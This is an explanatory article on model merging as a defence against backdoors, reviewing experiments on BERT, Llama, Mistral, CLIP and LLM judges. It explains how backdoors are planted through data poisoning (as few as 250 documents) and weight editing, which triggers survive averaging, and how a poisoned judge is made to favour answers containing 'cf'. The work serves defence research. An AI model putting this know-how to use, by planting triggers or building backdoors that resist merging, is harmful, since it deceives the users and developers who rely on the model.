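# Model merging as a defence against backdoors

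## What are model merging and backdoors?

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Merging needs no further training and often no data. A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, a pattern that an attacker has chosen in advance. On other inputs the model works normally. People who merge models often download them from strangers, and a merge can carry a stranger's backdoor into the new model. But averaging a backdoored model with others often weakens the backdoor, which makes merging a possible defence.

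### A backdoor in a film-review classifier

A sentiment classifier reads a review and labels it positive or negative. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) built such classifiers on BERT, a widely used language model, and put backdoors in them. For a test sentence that called a film lifeless, the model's confidence that the review was positive was 0.10%. Inserting the meaningless string "cf" in the middle of the sentence raised it to 100%. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, since one backdoored version labelled 93.1% of normal reviews correctly, compared with 92.9% for a clean classifier.

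Here "cf" is the trigger and "positive" is the target class, the output the attacker wants. Attackers prefer rare strings because a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor on unrelated inputs, where somebody would notice, and because later training on ordinary text would probably overwrite a common word's effect.

A trigger can also be subtler than a nonsense word. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) tests five kinds of text backdoor, whose triggers are rare words (such as "tq" inserted into a film review), a whole sentence ("I watched this movie"), an unusual sentence structure, a pattern of swapped synonyms, and a set of words that the attacker has tied to the target class. For image classifiers, the trigger is typically a small patch of pixels. The attacker's chosen output can be a behaviour rather than a label. For example, a backdoored chat model may comply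 with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

Attackers have two ways to put a backdoor in a model. The first is to poison the training data: the attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and changes their labels to the target class, so that the model learns to associate the two. Arora and colleagues mostly poisoned 20% of the training set, though their attacks also worked, less reliably, at 1%. Large language models can be backdoored with a far smaller share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.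 A developer who trains on public data can therefore publish a backdoored model without knowing it.

The second way is to edit the weights directly. Kurita and colleagues combined this with training. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and they replaced the embeddings of their trigger words with the average embedding of ten words typical of the target class, such as "great" and "amazing". This made the model treat "cf" roughly as praise even before further training strengthened the link. That training included a penalty term that helped the link survive the victim's later fine-tuning. *BadEdit* (2024) uses editing alone. It treats the pairing of trigger and output as knowledge to write into a language model's parameters, which takes only a few examples and little computing power.

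### Why models with a common ancestor can be merged

Most people who want a large model start with a base model that someone else has pre-trained on a lot of general data. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own purpose. As a result, a very large number of public models descend from a few base models.

Some people merge these descendants to get a better model for a single task. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an image model many times with different training settings and averaged the weights of a selection of the resulting models. The averaged model reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, compared with 90.78% for the best single model. Others want to combine skills, for example by merging a model that writes code with one that speaks Japanese. Merged models make up roughly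 30% of the Hugging Face Open LLM leaderboard, a public ranking of open language models, according to *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026).

Two networks trained from different random weights may compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. The 500th weight in one then has nothing to do with the 500th weight in the other, and a plain average of the two networks destroys what both have learned, as Crisostomi explains. Fine-tuning from a shared base largely avoids this, because pre-training has already fixed which neuron does what. Wortsman and colleagues describe such models as often lying in one basin of low error, meaning that weights between theirs also tend to give good models. Merging therefore usually requires a common architecture and a common initialisation, as Matena and Raffel (2021) state in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*. Where each model has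 its own final classification layer, they merge only the shared body.

### Task vectors and the merging formula

The standard notation for merging comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, parameter by parameter, and call the difference a task vector, τ. The task vector contains every change made by fine-tuning, so if fine-tuning added a backdoor, the change that produces it is in τ too, mixed with the useful changes.

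To merge n models, one multiplies each task vector by a number λ, its merging coefficient, and adds the results to the base:

merged weights = base weights + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

With a single task vector and λ = 1, this gives back the fine-tuned model. With λ = 0 the contribution vanishes.

Weight averaging sets every coefficient to 1/n. Each fine-tuned model is the base plus its own task vector, so the mean of n models is the base plus the mean of their task vectors. Task arithmetic instead gives all task vectors one fixed coefficient, which Ilharco and colleagues tune on held-out data. Later work often simply sets it to 0.3, regardless of how many models are merged.

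A toy model with two parameters shows the difference. Suppose the base weights are (1.0, 2.0), and two people fine-tune the base into models A and B.

| Model | Weights | Change from base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (1.0, 2.0) | – |
| A | (1.8, 2.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| B | (1.2, 1.4) | (0.2, −0.6) |
| Weight averaging, λ = 0.5 | (1.5, 1.8) | (0.5, −0.2) |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.3 | (1.3, 1.88) | (0.3, −0.12) |

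The task vectors add up to (1.0, −0.4). Averaging multiplies this sum by a coefficient of 0.5 and task arithmetic by 0.3, so with two models averaging keeps more of each contribution. With ten models, averaging keeps only 0.1 of each task vector, while task arithmetic still keeps 0.3. The coefficient determines how much of a malicious contributor's update reaches the merged model.

In the second parameter, the changes from A and B have opposite signs and partly cancel. This lowers accuracy, and several algorithms try to reduce the interference.

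TIES-Merging (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) first resets the small changes in each task vector to zero, keeping the largest 20% by default. For each parameter, it then picks the sign with the greater total movement and averages only the values with that sign. If we skip the first step in the toy example, the method moves the second parameter by B's full −0.6 and discards A's 0.2.

DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), deletes a random share p of the entries in the task vectors before another method merges them. It multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1−p), which keeps the expected size of the update the same. At p = 0.9, one entry in ten remains, at ten times its original value. The fine-tuned language models tested in the paper lost little performance as a result.

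Fisher merging, the method of Matena and Raffel, takes a weighted average of each parameter instead of a plain one. Each model's weight is its Fisher information for that parameter, which measures how much a small change in the parameter affects the model's predictions. A model therefore has the most influence on the parameters that most affect its predictions.

*AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) learns the coefficients instead of fixing them. It adjusts one λ for each task vector, or for each layer of each task vector, until the merged model gives confident predictions on unlabelled test inputs. On eight image tasks, this gave an average accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 69.1% for task arithmetic at its best setting, λ = 0.3. Training one model on all eight datasets together was still more accurate, at 88.9%.

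### How to tell whether a backdoor is gone

A backdoored model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. Careful researchers, such as Kurita and colleagues, measure ASR only on inputs that don't already belong to the target class. Otherwise, a positive review containing the trigger "cf" that the model correctly labels positive would count as a successful attack.

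An attacker wants both ASR and clean accuracy to be high, while a defender wants a low ASR without losing clean accuracy. The defender needs to check both, because a model that no longer works at all may also have a low ASR.

How low is low enough? Zero is usually the wrong standard for a classifier, because a model with no backdoor also makes mistakes, and some of them happen to match the attacker's wish. Its ASR on the same triggered inputs is the clean-model baseline. Suppose a tester adds a trigger to 1,000 negative reviews and counts how many come out as positive:

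| Invented example | Labelled positive | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 980 of 1,000 | 98% |
| Same model after merging | 200 of 1,000 | 20% |
| Clean model | 190 of 1,000 | 19% |

The attack success rate of 20% is close to the 19% for a clean model, one that nobody has tampered with, so at most a trace of the backdoor seems to be left. If the clean model had scored 2%, the same 20% would mean that a good part of the backdoor had survived.

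The baseline attack success rate (ASR) of a clean model varies widely between attacks and datasets. On SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, Arora and colleagues measured a clean BERT model's ASR at 3.8% when the trigger was an inserted sentence, 16.8% when it was a sentence structure, and 41.4% for the attack built on words tied to the target class. This is probably because the last two attacks rewrite the text, sometimes heavily, and so change the evidence available to any classifier, while an added sentence about having watched the film changes very little. The average over their five attacks was 18.4% on SST-2 but only 2.1% on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories. When the attacker's target output is a particular string of text, the baseline can be zero, because a clean model would not normally produce that string.

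The baseline is only an approximate lower bound. A merged model may make fewer ordinary mistakes than the clean model used for comparison, and this difference could mask a remnant of the backdoor.

### Cleaning a suspect model, or merging with a stranger

Research on merging and backdoors covers two situations. In the first, which Arora and colleagues study, a defender already has a model and has reason to distrust it. For example, a model downloaded from Hugging Face may turn out to contain a backdoor after months of use. The defender merges the suspect model with others to remove any backdoor. The other models must have the same architecture and perform the same task, so a sentiment classifier must be merged with other sentiment classifiers. They do not all have to be clean, as long as any backdoors in them respond to different triggers.

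In the second situation, someone merges models to combine their skills, not to remove a backdoor, and one of the models is malicious. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this could happen. An attacker might publish a model that scores very well on some task and wait for others to download and merge it. Or several companies might pool models that each has trained on private data, and one company might contribute a malicious model.

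The second situation, where each model brings a different skill, is harder for the defender because shrinking a task vector to weaken any backdoor also weakens the skill that the person merging wanted. When all the models do the same job, the defender can add more of them to shrink the suspect model's share without losing much accuracy, because the other models supply the skill that the suspect model loses.

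In either case the defender usually knows little. The trigger is secret, so the defender cannot measure the ASR by running triggered inputs through the model. Researchers can do that only because they planted the backdoor themselves. The defender usually cannot search the original training data for poisoned examples either, because it is unavailable. When several models come from outside, the defender does not know which one is bad, or whether any is. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, assume a defender who has only the model files and does not know where in the weights a backdoor might be. They also assume that the attacker knows neither the other models nor the merging algorithm.

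## How much of a backdoor does averaging with other models remove?

Arora and colleagues were the first to propose merging as a way to clean a backdoored model, at the ACL computational linguistics conference in August 2024. They report that merging six models lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by about 75% on average. When they averaged a backdoored film-review classifier with a single clean one, the ASR fell by less than half on average, and one kind of backdoor still worked 66.1% of the time. The result depends on how many other models the defender can find, what data those models were trained on, and how long the attacker trained the backdoored model.

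### The design of the 2024 experiments

The main experiments use BERT-base, a standard version of BERT, and four text datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, AG News contains news articles, and OLID contains tweets labelled offensive or not offensive. In QNLI, the model reads a question and a sentence and decides whether the sentence contains the answer.

For each dataset, Arora and colleagues trained one clean model and five backdoored ones, one for each kind of trigger. They trained each model for three passes through the data, with their usual poisoning rate of 20% for the backdoored models. Within a dataset, all five backdoors have the same target class: "negative" for film reviews, "not offensive" for tweets, "sports" for news and "yes" for the question pairs. The merge is a plain average of the models' weights.

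### One clean partner or five backdoored models

The results for SST-2 show how much the number of models matters. All figures are ASRs in percent.

| Trigger | Before merging | Merged with one clean model | All five backdoored models merged | Those five plus a clean model | Clean-model baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words (BadNet) | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence (InsertSent) | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
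| Sentence structure (Syntactic) | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms (LWS) | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words tied to the target (BITE) | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |
| Average | 95.0 | 51.3 | 25.5 | 23.1 | 18.4 |

When a backdoored model is averaged with one clean model, it still contributes half of every weight, which is enough to keep the rare-word and synonym backdoors working on most inputs. A 59.3% success rate would be enough for an attacker who wants to get bad reviews past a filter.

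The two-model merge is also an odd choice for a defender, because somebody who has a classifier for the same task and knows that it is clean can simply use that classifier. Merging is useful to a defender who doesn't know which models are clean, or has none that are. In the fourth column, which covers this case, every model in the merge has a backdoor, yet the average ASR is half of what it is after merging with one clean partner. Only one of the five models responds to any given trigger, and the other four treat it more or less as ordinary text. Adding a clean sixth model lowers the average by only another 2.5 points. The number of partners therefore matters more for this defence than whether they are clean, provided that their triggers differ.

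Merging did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. The six-model merge labelled about 93% of ordinary film reviews correctly, slightly more than the 92.4% that the backdoored models averaged individually.

### What remains above the clean-model baseline

Six-model merges on the other datasets gave ASRs from 2.8% to 50.5%. Most of that spread is unrelated to backdoors. The last column subtracts the clean-model baseline from the ASR after merging.

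| Dataset | ASR before merging | ASR after merging six models | Clean-model baseline | Excess over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| SST-2 | 95.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 | 4.7 |
| OLID | 96.8 | 50.5 | 42.4 | 8.1 |
| QNLI | 98.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 | 11.1 |

Ordinary classification errors inflate the attack success rate (ASR) on OLID, where half of the triggered tweets still get the attacker's label, "not offensive", after merging. A clean BERT model gives that label to 33.3% of offensive tweets even when the trigger is only a few meaningless strings. Such errors inflate the ASR less on AG News, where a classifier chooses among four classes and rarely mistakes a business story for sport.

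After merging, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed furthest above the baseline on QNLI, at 28.9% against 11.7% for the inserted-sentence backdoor and 31.5% against 14.0% for the synonym backdoor. Heavy poisoning seems to be the reason. With 10% of the QNLI training data poisoned instead of 20%, the average ASR after merging was 19.9%, and with 1% it was 19.2%, about four points above the baseline. The poisoning rate made less difference on SST-2, where the synonym backdoor's ASR after merging was 26.8% with 1% of the data poisoned and 32.0% with 20%.

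Across the four datasets, the average ASR fell from 95.4% to 25.7%, a drop of 73%. Clean models average 19.6%, so removing every backdoor completely would have lowered it by only about 79%. The six-model merge is therefore more effective than the headline 75% figure suggests, but a defender with only one other model to merge with can expect far less than that figure.

### Partners trained on other data

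In these experiments, all the merged models were trained on the same dataset, apart from the poisoned data. A defender who downloads models from the internet will rarely find ones that share a training dataset. Arora and colleagues therefore trained clean sentiment classifiers on three other collections of reviews (IMDB for films, Yelp for businesses and Amazon for products) and merged them with the backdoored SST-2 models.

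| Clean partners | Coefficient of the backdoored model | ASR, rare words | Average ASR, five triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1/2 | 59.3 | 51.3 |
| IMDB | 1/2 | 99.5 | 87.4 |
| Yelp | 1/2 | 84.8 | 73.8 |
| Amazon | 1/2 | 78.0 | 55.7 |
| IMDB and Yelp | 1/3 | 53.8 | 48.6 |
| IMDB and Amazon | 1/3 | 45.8 | 37.7 |
| Yelp and Amazon | 1/3 | 22.3 | 30.9 |
| IMDB, Yelp and Amazon | 1/4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |

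Merging with the IMDB model alone barely weakened the rare-word backdoor, although it had the same coefficient as the Amazon model and the clean SST-2 model. So the effect doesn't depend only on the coefficient, and some models are much better partners than others. IMDB is the smallest of the three review collections, so the model trained on it may have moved least from the base model and therefore done less to counteract the backdoor, but the experiment doesn't test this.

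Three partners together did nearly as well as the six-model merge on SST-2, at 25.6% against 23.1%, and the IMDB model helped as part of the group even though it didn't help alone. Clean accuracy fell by one to two points, which had not happened with the SST-2 partners.

In a harder test, the team took eight BERT sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face without knowing the details of their training. Apparently, some were trained on tweets and one on poems. The team merged each of the 28 possible pairs with a backdoored SST-2 model, and the ASR fell substantially for all five triggers. It came closest to the clean-model baseline for BITE, the attack built on words tied to the target class, but BITE also has by far the highest baseline, so merging had the least to remove.

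This test is the closest to what a defender would do, and its result is encouraging, but it covers a popular task and architecture. A defender with an unusual classifier may not find two public models to merge with, let alone five.

### Merging method and training length

More complex merging algorithms did not help much. On SST-2, the average ASR after a six-model merge was 23.1% for plain averaging, 23.5% for Fisher merging and 22.8% for TIES-Merging. The gaps on the other datasets were also small. The largest was on OLID, where the ASR was 47.2% for TIES and 50.5% for averaging. TIES did worse than averaging when the partner models were trained on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, so Arora and colleagues recommend averaging.

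Training length had a larger effect. The team trained clean and backdoored models for three, six and nine epochs and merged them in pairs. The defence weakened whenever the backdoored model had trained for longer than its clean partner. In the worst case, the backdoored model had trained for nine epochs and the clean one for three, and the merged model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 67.3%.

This is a problem for defenders because the attacker decides how long to train. Larger merges seem to be less sensitive. Six models with three possible training lengths each give 729 combinations, and the team tested 200 of them at random. The ASRs varied somewhat but stayed near the clean-model baseline. Random sampling is a mild test, however, because for any one trigger, only one of the 729 combinations merges a nine-epoch backdoored model with five three-epoch models, and an attacker would aim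 for that one.

The team also tested an attack by Kurita and colleagues, whose backdoor was strengthened to survive the victim's later fine-tuning. Merging a model that carried it with the other backdoored models neutralised it too. Evidently, a backdoor that survives further training on clean data may not survive a merge.

### Larger models and generated text

The defence worked at least as well on larger models. Arora and colleagues repeated the six-model experiment with RoBERTa-large, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned the last two with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. On SST-2, the average ASR after merging was 19.1% for RoBERTa-large and 17.0% for each of the other two, compared with 23.1% for BERT. They give no clean-model baselines for the larger models, so it isn't clear whether merging removed more of the backdoor or the larger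 models made fewer ordinary mistakes.

These are still classification tasks. For models that follow instructions and write text, the team took backdoored models from earlier research and merged them with a clean model. They tried three kinds of backdoor:

- **Biased judgements.** An attacker had poisoned a model's instruction tuning so that it judged texts to be positive whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The ASR fell from 92% to 18%, and the clean model's was 15%.
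- **Target strings.** Backdoored models from a 2023 competition produced a particular harmful string in response to a trigger. The ASR fell from 98.5% to 2.0%, where a clean model scores zero.
- **Product placement.** A model had learned to mention McDonald's in its answers. It did so in 3.4% of responses before the merge and 0.2% after it, against 0.1% for the clean model.

The third backdoor was so weak before the merge that removing it proves little. The first two results are surprisingly good for a merge with a clean model, given that the same method left BERT's rare-word backdoor at 59.3%.

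For the target-string models, the team also checked whether the merged model had kept its general abilities. It scored between the backdoored model and the clean one on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Clean model | Backdoored model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 56.4 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 72.5 | 67.4 | 70.4 |
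| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 61.8 | 50.0 | 55.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 57.0 | 45.3 | 53.0 |

The backdoor training had damaged this model, and merging repaired about half of the damage. The clean partner still scored higher than the merged model on every benchmark, so a defender who trusted the clean partner would again have had no reason to merge.

### What rival defences need

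Arora and colleagues compared the six-model merge with four other defences, two of which need the training data. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) makes the model unlearn training examples that are probably poisoned. Z-Defense searches for phrases that occur suspiciously often with one label and deletes every training example that contains them.

The other two inspect inputs while the model is in use. ONION uses a second language model, GPT-2 Large, to delete words that look out of place. DAN compares the model's internal representation of each input with those of clean examples and flags the outliers. A defender using DAN needs clean examples and the number of incoming inputs that are poisoned, which they would rarely know.

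The table gives the average ASR over the five triggers, in percent.

| Defence | What the defender needs | SST-2 | OLID | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Training data | 54.5 | 96.4 | 51.1 | 39.2 |
| Z-Defense | Training data | 39.6 | 57.1 | 40.8 | 35.5 |
| ONION | A second language model | 81.5 | 88.8 | 57.7 | 88.5 |
| DAN | Clean examples and the number of poisoned inputs | 29.4 | 27.2 | 19.2 | 3.2 |
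| Averaging six models | Five other models for the same task | 23.1 | 50.5 | 2.8 | 26.5 |
| No defence | – | 95.0 | 96.8 | 91.0 | 98.9 |

Averaging beats ABL, Z-Defense and ONION on every dataset. The abstract's claim that merging is consistently better than recent rivals doesn't hold for DAN, whose average ASR over the four datasets is 19.8%, compared with 25.7% for merging. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because DAN rejects suspicious inputs instead of labelling them. It can therefore reduce the ASR to zero even where a clean model would often make the mistake by itself. A merged classifier has to label every input, so it can't be expected to do much better than a clean one.

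The better argument for averaging is that in all 20 combinations of trigger and dataset tested, it left the ASR no more than 17.5 points above the clean-model baseline. Each rival defence did almost nothing in at least one case. Z-Defense left the ASR of the synonym backdoor on SST-2 at 96.6%, since no fixed phrase reveals that backdoor. ONION left the sentence-structure backdoor at 94.4%, since no single word looks out of place, and DAN left BITE at 79.9%.

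Arora and colleagues acknowledge that merging requires partners with the same architecture and task, and that they have no theory to predict how many partners a given backdoor requires. A defender who can't measure the attack success rate therefore can't tell whether three models were enough or a fourth is needed.

### Tests by other groups in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments also found that large merges remove backdoors, but their results for merges of two models were worse. On AG News, averaging six models had reduced the rare-word backdoor's ASR to 1.0%, whereas *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) reports an ASR of 75.2% after averaging two backdoored RoBERTa-large models. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), a backdoor's ASR fell from 91.67% in a merge of two language models to zero in a merge of seven.

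Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, tested averaging on language models that grade the answers of other models. One of their judges, built on Mistral 7B, scores each answer from 1 to 5, and another picks the better of two answers. They poisoned 10% of each judge's training data so that an answer containing the string "cf" would get the top score or be picked as the better one. Then they averaged the two poisoned judges with equal weights, which developers already do to get one judge with both skills.

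When the judge scored answers, merging removed the backdoor. The share of triggered answers with a top score fell from 93.8% to zero, and the average score fell from 4.9 to 1.62, close to the 1.51 that an unpoisoned judge gave. When the judge chose between two answers, the same kind of merge removed only about half of the backdoor's effect. The ASR fell from 95.0% to 58.8%, while an unpoisoned judge preferred the attacker's answer 22.5% of the time. It may be easier to change which of two answers a judge prefers than to raise a poor answer's score from 1 to 5. With only 80 test prompts, small differences don't mean much, but the gap between zero and 58.8% is far too large to be chance.

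Work on model fingerprints shows in more detail how the coefficient matters. A fingerprint is a backdoor that a model's owner installs so that they can prove somebody has copied the model, because a secret prompt produces a fixed response. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes how the technique grew out of backdoor research. In this setting the owner wants the backdoor to survive, and a thief may use merging to remove it.

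In *DNF*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put fingerprints into three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The trigger was a request in Shakespearean prose with certain word choices. They merged each model with one other model at nine ratios, using task arithmetic with two coefficients that add up to 1, which amounts to a weighted average. The table shows how often the fingerprint still worked.

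| Coefficient of the fingerprinted model | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Falcon3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 87% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 66% | 1% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fingerprint survives an equal mix of two models almost intact, then collapses as its coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.3. This fits the BERT experiments, where a coefficient of one half often left a working backdoor and a quarter or a sixth left little. The threshold varies with both the model and the trigger. In the fingerprint tests, fingerprints that used ordinary questions as triggers had largely vanished at 0.5. The next section covers why some backdoors resist dilution better than others.

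Unlike Arora and colleagues, Xu and colleagues also found a large difference between merging algorithms. Under TIES-Merging at a coefficient of 0.3, the fingerprint still worked 59% of the time in Mistral and 78% in Llama 3. In Falcon3 it worked every time, even at 0.1. This is probably because TIES averages each parameter only over the models that changed it substantially in the chosen direction, so a change that only one model made may hardly shrink. A defender who merges two models to remove a backdoor should therefore not assume that TIES works as well as averaging.

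All these experiments merge models once, but in decentralised training, several organisations fine-tune a shared model on private data and repeatedly average their updates. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, simulated 16 such participants, one of them an attacker whose model refused any request containing a trigger word. For the first twelve rounds, the honest participants' models behaved almost as if there were no attacker. Their refusals of triggered requests then rose, and by the last round the worst-affected honest model refused up to 78% of them, compared with 5% in a run without an attacker.

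Repeated averaging can increase a backdoored model's share of an honest participant's model. If the participant averages its model with the same backdoored model in every round, the backdoored model's share is one half after the first round, three quarters after the second and seven eighths after the third. Honest training between rounds counteracts this, and having more honest neighbours slows it down. But the attacker in the simulation ignored everyone else's updates and sent out a backdoored model every round, so the dilution that protects a single merge was never complete.

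## Why does averaging weaken some backdoors and not others?

A merge multiplies everything that a backdoored model has learned by that model's merging coefficient. If no other model responds to the trigger, the response shrinks, while the other models still support the correct answer. This explains why most ordinary backdoors disappear in large merges, but not why an attack called TrojViT still worked on 93.1% of triggered images after a merge of six models. The best explanation so far is that some triggers exploit a weakness of the base model, which merging never dilutes.

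### One model's trigger against every model's evidence

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest-scoring class. In an invented example, the true class of an image leads the attacker's target class by 4 points. In the backdoored model, the trigger adds 10 points to the target class's score, so the attack succeeds.

Suppose we average this model with clean models for the same task, and the scores average as the weights do. Each of the n models gives the true class a lead of 4, so the average lead is still 4. Only one model responds to the trigger, so the average push towards the target class is 10/n. This push is 5 points in a merge of two models, so the attack survives, but only 3.3 points in a merge of three, so it fails.

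If k of the models carry the same backdoor, the push is 10k/n, which exceeds 4 only if colluding attackers supply more than 40% of the models. Task arithmetic behaves differently because its coefficient is fixed. With λ = 0.3, one backdoored model gives the trigger a push of 3 points however many clean models are added, and each colluding model adds another 3.

| Toy example (true class leads by 4) | Points left to the trigger | Attack |
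|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 10 | succeeds |
| Average of two models | 5 | succeeds |
| Average of three models | 3.3 | fails |
| Average of six models, two colluding | 3.3 | fails |
| Average of six models, three colluding | 5 | succeeds |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.3, one backdoored model | 3 | fails |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.3, two colluding | 6 | succeeds |

Real inputs differ in how far the true class leads, which is probably why the rare-word backdoor still worked on some film reviews but not others after Arora and colleagues averaged the backdoored model with one clean model. Triggers also differ in how strongly they push the model towards the attacker's class. Longer training probably strengthens that push, which would explain why it made the backdoors harder to remove.

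The example assumes that every model has learned the task. When each model does a different task, only the base model and the attacker's own model support the true class on the attacker's task. Suppose the base model provides 1 point of the lead and fine-tuning provides the other 3. At λ = 0.3 the lead falls to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 points. The trigger still adds 3 points, so the attack that failed in the table now succeeds. Dilution weakens both the backdoor and the true class's lead, and the outcome depends on how well the base model could already do the task.

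### How the features of triggered images move

Zhang and colleagues looked for this dilution inside CLIP, a model that matches images with text and is used in most research on merging image classifiers. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features. A text encoder does the same for each class name, and the model picks the class whose features are most similar to the image's. Fine-tuning usually changes only the image encoder, so a backdoor has to move the features of triggered images towards those of the target class.

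When the backdoored model's coefficient was 1, plots of these features showed the triggered images in a tight cluster that the model assigned to the target class. As the coefficient fell, the images gradually drifted out of the cluster. At 0, where the backdoored model contributed nothing, they were scattered according to what they actually showed.

This fits a regularity called cross-task linearity, on which Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, build a defence. If two models come from the same base, a mixture of their weights produces approximately the same mixture of their features:

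features of (α × model A + (1 − α) × model B) ≈ α × features of A + (1 − α) × features of B

A backdoor can collapse suddenly even when the features move gradually, because the predicted class changes only when an image crosses a decision boundary. If most triggered inputs cross at about the same merging coefficient, the attack success rate (ASR) drops steeply. That may be why the fingerprints that Xu and colleagues tested collapsed over a narrow range of coefficients.

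The linear picture is only an approximation. Zhu and colleagues prove that its error is at most

½ × α(1 − α) × curvature × (distance between the models)²

Here the distance is between the two sets of weights, and the curvature measures how sharply the output bends along the straight line between them. The toy calculation is therefore less reliable the further apart the models have moved in fine-tuning. It is also less reliable for an equal mix of two models, where α(1 − α) is 0.25, than for a nine-to-one mix, where it is 0.09. So it is least reliable for two-model merges, which also gave the most varied results in the text experiments.

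Zhang and colleagues found that, with one kind of trigger, some images were classified as the target class at merging coefficients of 0 and 1 but not at 0.3. CLIP compares classes by a linear function of the features, so the features can't have moved in an exactly straight line as the coefficient changed.

### Ordinary backdoors in merges of six tasks

The same team measured how well existing image attacks survive a merge. They put a backdoor into a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They then merged it with clean models for five other tasks: recognising cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. The trigger was a patch covering 1% of the image. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR100 in percent.

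| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 4.99 | 1.98 | 1.20 | 3.77 |
| LabelConsistent | 89.49 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| TrojanNN | 100 | 8.36 | 2.41 | 1.62 | 5.53 |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100 | 20.88 | 12.89 | 5.44 | 28.29 |
| No attack | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

RegMean chooses the coefficients so that each layer of the merged model gives outputs close to those of the original models.

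BadNets, which uses a fixed patch, fell from 100% to 4.99% under task arithmetic and lower still under the other methods. When the backdoored model was trained on ImageNet100, a 100-class selection of ImageNet, BadNets fell to 1.09%. These merges contained no second model for the attacked task, so the defence can work without one. CLIP recognises many everyday objects without fine-tuning, which probably gave the true class enough of a lead.

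TrojanNN and Dynamic Backdoor survived better than the other two attacks. Both optimise the trigger pattern instead of using an arbitrary one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pattern found by Dynamic Backdoor may have some effect even on a model without the backdoor. If so, part of the attack wouldn't depend on the coefficient.

### A backdoor that survives six-model averaging

Yang and colleagues got a very different result with the same kind of CLIP model. They used TrojViT, an attack made for vision transformers, the type of network in CLIP's image encoder. Their merges also covered six tasks: classifying satellite images (RESISC45 and EuroSAT), handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), makes of car (Cars) and textures (DTD).

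In the main experiment, the RESISC45 and EuroSAT models had backdoors and the other four were clean. Plain averaging gave each model a coefficient of one sixth, about half the 0.3 at which BadNets had collapsed, yet the average ASR on the two attacked tasks fell from 99.2% to just 93.1%. Clean models scored 33.2% on the same triggered images. In a larger version of CLIP, the ASR after averaging was 75.3%, compared with 9.4% for clean models.

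In backdoor succession, the merged model inherits the backdoor of a model that went into it. In backdoor transfer, the harm also spreads to tasks whose own models were clean. In the main reported example of transfer, the clean SVHN model had an attack success rate of 36.2%, while the merged model had one of 73.2% on the same task. The proposed explanation is that a task vector has a part that is useful for many tasks and a part that is specific to one. A backdoor in the general part would affect every task of the merged model.

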